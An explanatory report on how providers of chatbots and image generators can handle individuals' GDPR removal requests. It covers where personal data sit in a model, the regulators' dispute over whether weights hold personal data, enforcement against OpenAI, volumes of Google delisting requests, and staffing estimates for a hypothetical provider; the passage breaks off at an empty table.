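# Handling thousands of individuals' removal requests for deployed generative models

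## What a removal request asks of a deployed model

A removal request is a person's request that the provider of an AI system stop producing, or stop holding, information about them. The companies behind chatbots and image generators receive such requests because their models learned from huge collections of web pages, books and pictures, much of it about people who never dealt with the company. Search engines have handled similar requests since 2014, when the European Union's highest court ruled that people may ask for certain links to be removed from the results for their name. That remedy, called delisting, is fairly simple to carry out because the search engine only has to drop the link, and the page stays online. Removal is harder from a generative model because its answers draw on several stores of data, and one of them, the numbers that training produced, has no separate entry for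 any one person.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs removal requests. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to answer them.

### One request and the places it concerns

Mia Müller, a hypothetical user, types her name into a hypothetical company's chatbot. It replies in three sentences that she lives in Kassel, works as an accountant, and was convicted of fraud in 2019. The first two are true, but the third is false. She writes to the company: "Your chatbot tells people I am a criminal. Delete everything you have about me." The company also runs an image generator, sells other businesses access to its models, and receives 6,000 removal requests a month. All figures about the company are assumptions.

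Müller cannot know which part of the system produced the sentence about fraud. Her data may be in the training corpus, the stored text and images from which the provider trains its models, for example in a page from a local newspaper or a professional register. If training on those pages left a usable trace, her data may also be in the weights, the numbers inside the trained model that determine its answers. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or stored documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. The sentence about fraud may then come straight from a fetched page, perhaps one about another person with the same name. The provider also keeps logs of conversations, and some chatbots have a "memory" of facts about their users, so Müller may appear in records of her own chats and those of a neighbour who asked about her. Other organisations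 may hold copies too, such as a business that downloaded the weights, a research group that received part of the corpus, or a customer that connected the model to its own documents.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that someone may believe a model contains data about them when the answer came from a web search or an attached knowledge base. The provider must handle requests about a knowledge base it attached, but if a customer attached it, the person has to turn to the customer.

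The fraud conviction may also not be stored anywhere, so Müller's most urgent complaint may have no source that anyone could delete. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, gives the example of a program that combines random names with random birthdays. The program contains no personal data, yet it generates some, at least for readers who think the results concern real people. A language model can do much the same when no other output is more probable.

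### What each remedy reaches

Providers have four main remedies. Output blocking stops or rewrites an answer without changing the weights. Deletion from the corpus removes documents about a person, or the passages that mention them, from the stored training data. Unlearning alters an existing model so that it behaves, at least roughly, as if it had not learned from those documents. Retraining produces new weights from a corpus that no longer includes those documents. Two simpler measures are often what a case needs. Providers can exclude a page from retrieval, and they can delete entries from logs and memory as they would from any database.

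| Where the data sit | What reaches them | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Deletion from the corpus | Every model already trained on it; the original web page |
| Weights | Retraining; unlearning, to a degree that needs testing | Retrieval, logs, older copies of the weights |
| Retrieval | Excluding the page, or all lookups for the person's name | The weights, which may yield the same statement unaided |
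| Logs and memory | Ordinary deletion | Everything outside the provider's user records |
| Copies held by others | Notice to the holders, and contracts that oblige them to act | Copies whose holders the provider cannot find or bind |
| Nowhere (the model made the statement up) | Output blocking | The model's tendency to make up others |

Output blocking appears only in the last row because it removes no stored data. It can still suppress an answer that came from the weights or from retrieval, which may be the most valuable thing a provider can do in the short term for someone in Müller's position.

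Deleting data from the training corpus does not fully answer a removal request. If the provider deleted every page about Müller from its corpus tonight, the chatbot would still give the same answers about Müller tomorrow, because training finished months ago. The CNIL therefore recommends that controllers tell the person making a request whether they have interpreted it as concerning the training data or the model, especially when a change to the data has not yet been applied to the model.

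### The GDPR rules behind a request

Providers seldom have people's consent to train on scraped web pages. They commonly rely on "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f) instead. This ground has three conditions: the controller pursues a lawful and real interest, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The choice has a price. Whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest, the right to object under Article 21 applies, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recalls in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). (The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities.)

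To object, a person must give reasons that relate to their own situation. The provider must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or unless it needs the data for legal claims. Müller's reason is that strangers who look her up read about a conviction that never happened.

Under Article 17, the right to erasure, a person can demand deletion when the controller no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws consent, when an objection succeeds, when the controller had no lawful basis for using the data, when the law requires erasure, or when an online service collected the data from a child. The CNIL treats erasure from a model as following essentially from the right to object, which fits how most of this data was collected. Its example of unlawful processing is a case where a person shows a controller that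 the training set holds sensitive data about them, such as health data, that no exception allowed the controller to use.

The right to erasure in Article 17 does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. For a chatbot, the exception for expression and information will probably matter most, since users have good reason to ask about ministers and company directors. It offers little support for falsely telling them that a private accountant committed fraud. Article 16 separately entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected.

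Under Article 12, the provider must tell the person what it has done without undue delay, and within one month of receiving the request at the latest. It may take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If Müller's message arrives on 3 March, the provider must answer by 3 April, or notify her of an extension by then and answer by 3 June. If it refuses her request, it must tell her within the first month, give its reasons, and mention her right to complain to an authority or go to court. The provider may refuse a request or charge for it if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. These deadlines apply regardless of when the next model is due, so the CNIL suggests filters as a stopgap when retraining cannot happen in time.

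Article 11 covers controllers that cannot tell whose data they hold. A provider need not keep or collect identifying details just to answer later requests. If it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. This helps providers, whose corpora have no index of people, but they cannot simply reply "we cannot find you" and do nothing more. The CNIL expects them to say what extra information would help, such as a username, an image, a web address or the prompt that brought up the data. They may ask for proof that the data belong to the requester only if they have reasonable doubts, and may use the extra information only to handle the request.

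Article 19 requires a controller that erases or corrects data to notify each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For shared datasets, the CNIL advises using the licence to require anyone who reuses the data to pass on objections and erasures. A controller can feasibly notify a few hundred paying customers, but it has little hope of reaching anonymous users who have downloaded a model's weights from a public site.

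### Whether weights contain personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The training corpus and the logs plainly contain such data, but European authorities disagree over whether the weights, which are billions of learned numbers, can meet the definition.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that they cannot. Its argument starts with how text enters a model. Software cuts the text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied", the source of the invented requester's name) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same "ogen" ends "personenbezogen", which has nothing to do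 with lying. During training the model acquires numbers that express how tokens go together, but no record with Mia Müller's name on it. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely in some contexts than "he", which would give "Mühe" ("effort").

The Court of Justice of the EU has accepted IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner argues that each of these refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, whereas a token refers to nobody and the learned relations between tokens reflect patterns of language. On this view, the information in the weights does not "relate" to anyone, so it does not matter whether somebody has the means to identify people.

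Researchers have made models reproduce passages of their training data, including personal details. The Hamburg Commissioner answers this objection by saying that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and that the Court counts only lawful means of identification that do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise and time, and the attacker needs the training data to check the results. One research team put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars, but according to the paper, that sum covers 25 million queries and not the skilled labour or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately defeating a provider's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

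Five months later, the EDPB contradicted the central step of the Hamburg argument in an opinion that the Irish authority had requested. It held that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, where it takes a mathematical form but people can still extract it. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data also counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They look at how distinctive the training records are, who has access to the model, how much identification would cost and what current technology allows.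 A model on a company's internal server may therefore pass the test but fail it once the model is public. The EDPB leaves the outcome to case-by-case assessment.

This test is hard for a general chatbot to pass. A model fails if personal data about even one person can be extracted, so a low average rate of leakage does not help. Accidental disclosure also counts, which considerably weakens Hamburg's point about laborious attacks, since Müller only typed in her own name. Surviving known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from a provider's documentation that the provider's measures worked, it may find the provider in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also rules out anonymity for any model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A chatbot comes close to that description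 if it readily tells users who a named politician is.

By this reasoning, the CNIL considers large language models fed by public sources generally not anonymous, since they can provide information about people, especially public figures. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), likewise states that such models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, so German regulators do not all share Hamburg's position. Denmark's authority takes a view similar to Hamburg's, and had already compared a model to a statistical report in 2023.

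Others go further than the CNIL. The abstract of *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* describes some models as personal data themselves, with rights of access, correction and erasure that extend to what is embedded in them. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher Ted argues that a model trained on most of the web could not realistically count as anonymous. He reasons that developers could remove the personal data from the training set without loss if it played no part in the model, and the evidence suggests that they cannot. He also distrusts percentages, because failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset exposes half a million of them.

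VISCHER argues that a model contains personal data only from the standpoint of people who are reasonably likely to write a prompt that brings the data out and who can tell whom the output concerns. For a company that uses a model to sort invoices, it may contain none. VISCHER therefore rejects both the Hamburg thesis and the opposite view that models always contain personal data. If they always did, the firm points out, anyone who had a model file on a computer, perhaps without knowing it, would automatically become a controller.

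Hamburg's position looks the weakest of these for a public chatbot, even though its account of tokens is accurate. The paper rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores the original training data from the weights. That is true of the training data as a whole, but for a single memorised fact the right prompt works very much like a key, as VISCHER also observes. Users of a public chatbot can be expected to type in names, so VISCHER's approach and the CNIL's will often agree about well-known people. They may differ over someone like Müller, who appears on a handful of pages. VISCHER would expect the model to have memorised nothing about her, while the EDPB would want the provider to show it.

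### What follows for the provider

On the Hamburg view, Müller has no claim against the weights, and the provider never has to unlearn or retrain because of her request. But training must still comply with the GDPR and respect people's rights, so her objection applies to the training corpus. She can also demand access, correction and, where the conditions are met, erasure for the chatbot's input and output. The Hamburg Commissioner discusses almost exactly her case, in which a person enters their name into a chatbot and receives false information about themselves.

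Under the EDPB's test, a provider can try to prove that its model is anonymous, using design records, test reports and a risk assessment. If it succeeds, the weights fall outside the GDPR; otherwise, every right in the GDPR applies to them. A filter on the chatbot's answers may reduce what users can obtain through queries, but it does nothing against someone with direct access to the weights, which the EDPB also wants authorities to consider. Regulators are still working on ways to measure the risk. The CNIL (2025) announced a joint project, PANAME, to build a software library that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

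The CNIL considers that the rights apply to a model's weights, but that what the provider must do about them depends on proportionality. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause, expressly including false statements that accuse someone of a crime or report them dead, against the provider's freedom to conduct a business. It assesses the latter by how feasible the remedy is and how much computing, money, staff and environmental damage it would involve. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that properly informs users about the roles of such people. The provider may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a real person's claim, and the provider must in principle propose a solution, even though the person had not objected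 to the use of the data for training.

The CNIL warns that providers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now if unlearning or identification techniques improve, so a provider that refuses a request on grounds of cost needs to date the refusal and review it later. A provider that can neither confirm nor rule out that its model memorised someone's data should also tell that person so.

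All three views require the provider to do work on the corpus, retrieval, logs and outputs, and they differ only on the weights. The example provider therefore adopts the CNIL's position as its working rule. It treats its language model as containing personal data and decides case by case what remedy is proportionate. If a court later sides with Hamburg, the provider will have done more than it needed to, which is a less serious mistake than doing too little.

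### The pending amendments to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws, on 19 November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that its two halves have moved at different speeds. The half that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the half that amends the GDPR has not reached the trilogue, where Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text. The GDPR's rules on removal requests therefore still apply unchanged in December 2026.

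Parts of the Commission's text bear directly on removal. One would make the definition of personal data relative, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. Providers could have used that to argue that their weights fall outside the law. Another, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The association EAIF (2026) describes the right to object in that article as one that controllers cannot override. Such a right would be stronger than the one in Article 21, which lets a provider answer an objection with compelling grounds of its own. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) feared instead that companies could read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful, and that the right to object would become ineffective in practice.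 The two readings are compatible, because an absolute right to object does little for a person who doesn't know that a corpus includes her, or who finds out after training.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to the summary in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they also considered the AI provision unnecessary and wanted clarity on the right to object if it stayed. In April, the news service Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* that a compromise text from the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c. On 21 October, however, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that this position includes a new article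 allowing AI developers and operators to rely on legitimate interest.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council's version keeps Article 6 as the legal basis, together with a right to object. The Council's version also keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the dispute over weights would continue under the present wording. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and any part of the text may change until the institutions agree. Even if the Council's version were adopted unchanged, the ordinary request would look much as it does now, since many providers already rely on legitimate interest.

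### California and Switzerland

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to have a business delete personal information that it collected from them. This right doesn't cover a scraped newspaper page, which was not collected from the person it describes, and the Act also excludes most information that is lawfully available to the public. If Müller lived in Fresno, she would have a good claim to the deletion of her chat logs but a poor one to the deletion of web pages from the corpus. The business would have 45 days to respond, with one possible extension of another 45. California's legislature has been more explicit than the EU's about model weights. An amendment in force since January 2025 lists AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information among the formats in which such information can exist, so the Hamburg argument would have little chance there.

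Swiss law is closer to the GDPR, and VISCHER considers the definition of personal data basically the same in both. Under the Swiss Data Protection Act, a person can expressly forbid a company to process their data. If the company continues, it infringes their personality rights unless it can show a justification such as an overriding interest, and the person can sue for deletion in the civil courts.

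## Receiving requests and planning for their number

Müller's complaint counts as a removal request even though she sent it in an ordinary message, because the GDPR prescribes no form for one. The one-month response period starts whether she fills in a web form or emails the company's privacy team. Companies still prefer web forms because they can use them to collect the details a reviewer needs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its first such forms in 2023 under pressure from Italy.

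### The Italian case against OpenAI

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it offered to suspend the ban if, by the end of the month, OpenAI met the conditions listed in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, tools to have inaccurate statements about them corrected, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to give non-users an easy way to object to the use of their data for the algorithms.

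OpenAI made the changes within weeks, and the service returned at the end of April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a mechanism for erasing information that people consider inaccurate, and a form that let European users keep their chats out of training. ThePrint reported that people who objected to training had to supply detailed personal information and relevant prompts as evidence that OpenAI was processing their data. People complaining therefore had to do the first step of the investigation themselves, and OpenAI's present form still requires this.

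OpenAI had a removal form but could not always do what people asked. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure after OpenAI refused the person's request to correct or delete inaccurate details. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company said it could not correct the data in isolation. It could block prompts containing the person's name, but that is a crude remedy for one wrong detail. OpenAI's removal form that year warned that a request did not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's answers.

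The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros in a decision of 2 November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes this as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking users' ages, had not reported the breach to the Garante, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. None of these findings concerned how OpenAI handled an individual's removal request.

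OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full sum, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on which authority was competent (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its proceedings but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete before that date. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, the court held that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. It did not examine OpenAI's other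 objections, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training.

*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. It also credits the 2023 ban with quick, concrete changes to the product. For someone like Müller, that ban of about four weeks achieved more than the fine did.

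The ruling also affects where complaints end up. If Müller's complaint were about ChatGPT, she could still take it to her German authority, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission would lead the case. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how one person's complaint to the Dutch authority about OpenAI ended in a settlement, which the Commission recorded in May 2025. The Commission also has many other complaints to handle, and the number it received rose by a record 45% in 2025, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026).

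Canadian regulators have since put similar pressure on OpenAI. Their joint report, available from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, OIPC BC, focuses on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began in 2023. Dataconomy reported that after the investigation, OpenAI agreed to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells them. So regulators still found this process unclear three years after the Italian ban.

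### OpenAI's current form

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the current procedure. Anyone may make a request, with or without an account. A legally authorised representative may make one on someone's behalf, and OpenAI may ask for proof of that authority. The requester opens the company's privacy portal, chooses the option for removing personal data from ChatGPT responses, and supplies five things.

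The first is the personal details that appear in the answers, such as a name, email address or phone number. Müller would give her name and could add the town and the supposed conviction.

The next field is for links to specific chats that mention those details, which show a reviewer the exact question and answer. OpenAI also advises people to include any web addresses that the chat refers to, which may reveal that the statement came from a fetched page. But the field suits people who saw the answer themselves. If a neighbour told Müller about it, she has no link, and the chatbot may say something different when she types in her own name.

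The third field is for detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. This wording is close to the test that the EU's highest court set for search engines in 2014. OpenAI says that it judges accuracy on the evidence supplied with the request and cannot independently investigate disputed facts. This is difficult for a victim of an invented statement, who has to prove that something did not happen. Müller could send a certificate from the German criminal records register, but a person falsely said to have harassed a colleague has no comparable document.

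The fourth item is proof of identity, such as a government-issued document. OpenAI asks every requester for this proof, although the CNIL accepts asking for it only where there is reasonable doubt about the requester's identity. The last item is a contact email address.

If OpenAI approves the request, the information should no longer appear in ChatGPT's answers, but it stays on websites and in search engines. OpenAI does not tell requesters on this page whether it also deletes anything from its training data or changes the model's weights, or how long a decision takes. Nor does it mention the GDPR's one-month limit, which applies regardless.

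OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also provides an email address for people who prefer not to use the portal. Under the policy, OpenAI considers requests about inaccurate output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for its business customers, so a person whose data appear in a customer's own chatbot may mistakenly send a request to OpenAI instead of the customer.

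### Channels at other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI have the same deadlines as OpenAI whenever they act as controllers for people in Europe, regardless of their request forms. Regulators forced two of the companies to change how they use people's posts for training. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, Meta held talks with the Irish authority and in June 2024 paused a plan to train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed training in May 2025 with improved notices and ways to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to court over the use of European users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

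These cases are about people's control over their own posts. Müller may never have posted anything on either platform, and her complaint is about what a chatbot tells others. OpenAI's form fits that complaint much better than a form for objecting to training. A provider that has only an objection form will receive complaints like hers through it, and its staff must then notice that the person is asking for something else.

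Google Search has the longest experience with removal forms, but in October 2026 a court in Milan found its procedure inadequate. D'Enrico (2026), in *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*, reports that Google had until 15 November to let people attach supporting documents and to give understandable, case-specific reasons for refusals, or pay 20,000 euros for each day of delay. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, the court found Google's replies too standardised and automated to satisfy Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR. In Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), Google says that dedicated teams meticulously examine each case and that it will appeal. Both GDPR articles also apply to AI providers. If the ruling stands, a provider will have difficulty defending identical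 refusals to thousands of people.

Google also publishes how many delisting requests it receives, though these figures cover links in Google Search and not answers from its chatbot, Gemini. No comparable public figures seem to exist for chatbots. OpenAI gives no request counts in its help article or its privacy policy. Anyone planning a removal team for a chatbot therefore has to start from the search figures.

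### The volume of delisting requests

Google opened its delisting form on 29 May 2014 and received 27,441 requests in the first week. By mid-February 2025 it had received 1,728,375 requests for 6,809,234 URLs, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. The table converts Google's weekly running totals into monthly averages. Each year covers 52 weeks, and the averages are rounded to the nearest hundred.

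| Year | Requests a month | URLs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13,500 | 47,700 |
| 2016 | 12,900 | 44,600 |
| 2017 | 10,300 | 41,400 |
| 2018 | 10,300 | 47,700 |
| 2019 | 9,900 | 45,800 |
| 2020 | 13,000 | 49,000 |
| 2021 | 14,900 | 57,400 |
| 2022 | 12,500 | 47,700 |
| 2023 | 13,400 | 49,400 |
| 2024 | 14,800 | 67,800 |

The figure of 47,000 delisting requests a month, sometimes quoted for the years up to 2019, must refer to URLs. From January 2016 to May 2019, Google's totals grew by about 45,000 URLs a month but only 11,000 requests. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that in December 2019 Google removed 65,063 URLs it had counted in error, which may explain part of the gap between 45,000 and 47,000. A manager who took 47,000 as the number of people writing in each month would hire about four times as many staff as needed.

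Demand fell by about a quarter between 2015 and 2019, then rose again, and in 2024 it was higher than in 2015. The average request also grew, from 3.5 URLs in 2015 to 4.6 in 2024. About 20% of the URLs came from 1% of requesters. An AI provider should therefore count the statements that people complain about as well as the requests, or it may not notice that each request is taking longer.

Google took 85 days to decide on a URL in 2014 and six days in 2019. Better tools or more practised reviewers may well have helped, but Google was also receiving about 100,000 URLs a month in the last seven months of 2014, more than twice as many as in 2019. When requests arrive faster than a team can decide them, the queue grows, and the wait can reach months even if each decision takes the same time as before. When demand then falls, the wait drops sharply. It is therefore impossible to tell from the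 two decision times alone how much of the improvement came from faster work.

Google's published totals exclude spam. In July 2017 the company reported that some senders had inflated its counts by using automated systems to submit requests, through the web form or by other means. Google had become quicker at recognising these requests and removed them from the statistics. Building and running the filter still takes work, so the real workload is somewhat larger than the published totals suggest.

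### Signs of further growth

In Poland, requests for Google to remove search results rose about 75%, from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), which relays a newspaper's account of Google's figures, says that most of the requests concern false content. It mentions that AI can spread such content faster but offers no evidence that AI caused the rise. One country's figures may also reflect a local news story or a company that files requests for clients. Still, they show that demand can rise this sharply within a year, even for a remedy that people have had for more than a decade.

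AI has also made requests easier to write. Müller could ask the chatbot that slandered her to draft her complaint, and get two pages of legal articles and deadlines within seconds. The best evidence on this comes from access requests, in which people ask an organisation for a copy of their data. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026) report in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* that organisations have seen a meaningful rise in both the number and complexity of these requests. The AI-drafted letters are often long, unclear and too broad, and they mix up different rights. In *No human in the loop?*, Given and Hong (2026) describe a possible loop in which people feed an organisation's reply back into the tool, which produces further questions and complaints.

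The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has heard the same about freedom of information requests, which people send to public authorities. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI may explain the increase many authorities saw in 2025. These accounts all rest on what practitioners say and include no count of AI-written letters, and removal requests may behave differently from access requests. It is still plausible that AI increases the number of requests, because a convincing letter now takes almost no effort to write. A platform that forwards one request to many companies, as California's does for data brokers, reduces the effort further.

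A provider can't reject a request just because a machine wrote it. The ICO published guidance on AI-assisted access requests on 11 November 2026, which Judge-Raza and Parsons summarise. A request remains valid if it cites the wrong law or includes unrelated demands, which the organisation should handle separately. Length and repetition do not necessarily make a request complex enough to justify an extension. An organisation can refuse a request as excessive only if it has facts to support this, for instance that the same person keeps sending requests or clearly means to harass it. The guidance covers access requests under UK law, but a provider would be wise to treat removal requests the same way.

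### How many reviewers the example provider needs

The example provider receives 6,000 removal requests a month, about 40% of what Google received for Search in 2024. Assume that each takes a reviewer 45 minutes on average, including correspondence, attempts to reproduce the answer, the decision and the reply. Assume also that a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for casework after holidays, illness, training and meetings.

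The work then comes to 6,000 × 0.75 = 4,500 hours a month. Dividing by 120 gives 37.5, so the provider needs 38 reviewers, who could handle only 80 more requests a month. Google received about a third more requests in its busiest week of 2024 than in its average week, so a team of exactly 38 would sometimes fall behind even in a normal year.

Suppose the provider hires 30 people instead. They have 3,600 hours a month and can finish 4,800 requests, which leaves 1,200 unfinished. After four months, 4,800 requests are waiting, which is a full month's work for the team. If reviewers take requests in order of arrival, each new one then waits a month before anyone opens it, and the provider misses the ordinary deadline for almost everyone. After a year, the queue holds 14,400 requests and the wait is three months, the longest the GDPR allows even with an extension. A provider that has hired too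 few people is in a weak position to claim extensions for everybody.

To clear the 4,800 waiting requests within three months, the provider has to finish 7,600 a month. This takes 5,700 hours, or 48 reviewers, ten more than it would have needed to avoid the backlog. It also has to find and train the reviewers it lacks while the queue keeps growing.

In these estimates, the number of reviewers needed depends much more on how many requests arrive than on how long they are. If demand rose as it did in Poland, to about 10,500 requests a month, the provider would need 66 reviewers instead of 38. If half of all requests took five minutes longer to read because an AI had padded them out, that would add 250 hours of work, and the provider would need 40 reviewers.

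### Reducing the work per request

The 45 minutes is an average across two kinds of request. We assume that 60% arrive with everything the reviewer needs and take 37 minutes each. The other 40% lack something, such as the prompt or the disputed sentence, and take 57 minutes each because the reviewer has to write back, wait for a reply, and reread the case.

Better form fields help with the second kind. The provider's form starts by asking whether the person is concerned about their own account and chats, about what the system tells other people, or both. It then asks:

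- which product gave the answer, and roughly when
- the exact prompt, with a link, a screenshot or a copy of the answer
- which statement is wrong or unwelcome, and why
- any web pages that the answer cited
- whether the statement puts anyone in danger

People can attach documents, as the Milan court required of Google. Those who only heard about the answer from others can say so and describe what they heard. The form must accept requests with empty fields, since a person doesn't lose their rights by leaving a box blank. If these changes cut the share of incomplete requests from 40% to 15%, the average time per request falls to 40 minutes and the workload to 4,000 hours, which 34 reviewers can handle.

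Grouping related requests saves reviewers from repeating work. By May 2019 about 502,000 requesters had sent Google some 809,000 delisting requests, or 1.6 each on average, so a removal team should expect many people to send more than one. Some requests from different people also share a cause. If a chatbot misreads one newspaper article and accuses twelve employees of the same firm of fraud, a reviewer only needs to trace the error once. If 600 of the 6,000 requests belong to such groups and take ten minutes each instead of 40, the workload falls to 3,700 hours, or 31 reviewers.

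To recognise repeats, the provider must keep a record of earlier requests, including those it has granted. OpenAI similarly keeps an audit record of people's data deletion requests so that it can verify that it complied. Everyone in a group still needs an individual decision and reply, and each request keeps its own deadline. The software should only propose groups, because merging the cases of two different women called Mia Müller would do more damage than handling one woman's case twice.

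Sorting software can identify messages that do not belong in the queue, such as spam of the kind Google described, requests to remove a link from a search engine, and requests from users to delete their own chats, which they can often do in their account settings. It can also separate the removal request in a long AI-drafted letter from the unrelated demands around it. This estimate assumes that the software correctly picks out 900 misdirected messages a month and that a reviewer spends five minutes checking each one and redirecting the sender. The remaining 4,500 requests take 40 minutes each.

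| Measure, each added to the one before (all figures assumed) | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 38 |
| Better form fields | 4,000 | 34 |
| Grouping of repeats | 3,700 | 31 |
| Automated sorting | 3,175 | 27 |

The team of 30 that was falling behind by 1,200 requests a month can now keep up, with 425 hours to spare for busy weeks. The time saved depends on the order of the steps and on percentages that the provider can learn only by measuring its own requests. Cutting the team based on the table would be unwise before the provider has several months of real figures.

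Sorting also introduces a new kind of mistake. If the software wrongly sets aside 2% of the 4,500 genuine requests, 90 requests a month go into the pile for spam and misdirected mail, and someone like Müller may get a reply explaining how to delete her chat history. The five-minute check is meant to catch these errors, so the reviewer has to read the person's message as well as the software's label.

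## Checking who is asking and which person is meant

When Müller's complaint reaches a reviewer, someone else may have written it in her name, and the chatbot's answer may be about a different Mia Müller. According to Lauradoux (2022), in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, a controller has to establish who the requester is and then whether that identity matches the data. An identity card helps only with the first step, because every Mia Müller in Germany can produce a genuine card with that name.

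### When a provider may ask for proof of identity

Article 12(6) of the GDPR allows a provider to ask for proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request. Those doubts should come from the case itself. A reviewer would have reasonable doubts if a request about Müller came from an address that had sent requests in four other people's names that week, or if the requester got her town wrong. A company that asks everyone for identity information as a general policy may breach the GDPR, according to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*. Even when the doubt is reasonable, asking for a passport copy may be excessive if a verification email would resolve it.

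OpenAI asks every requester for proof. It could argue that doubt is always reasonable when the requester has no account, because it cannot tell from a name on a form who typed it. But then the reasonable-doubt condition in Article 12(6) would never protect anyone without an account. Proof would also achieve little in Müller's case. Whether an accusation is false doesn't depend on who reports it, and if she never had an account, OpenAI has no earlier record to compare with her card.

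### What each kind of proof shows

The GDPR sets no number of days for keeping evidence of identity, but the provider must delete the evidence once it is no longer needed. After a successful check, a short note in the case file is usually enough. The times in the table are assumptions for the example provider.

| Proof | What it shows | Reviewer's time and other costs | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
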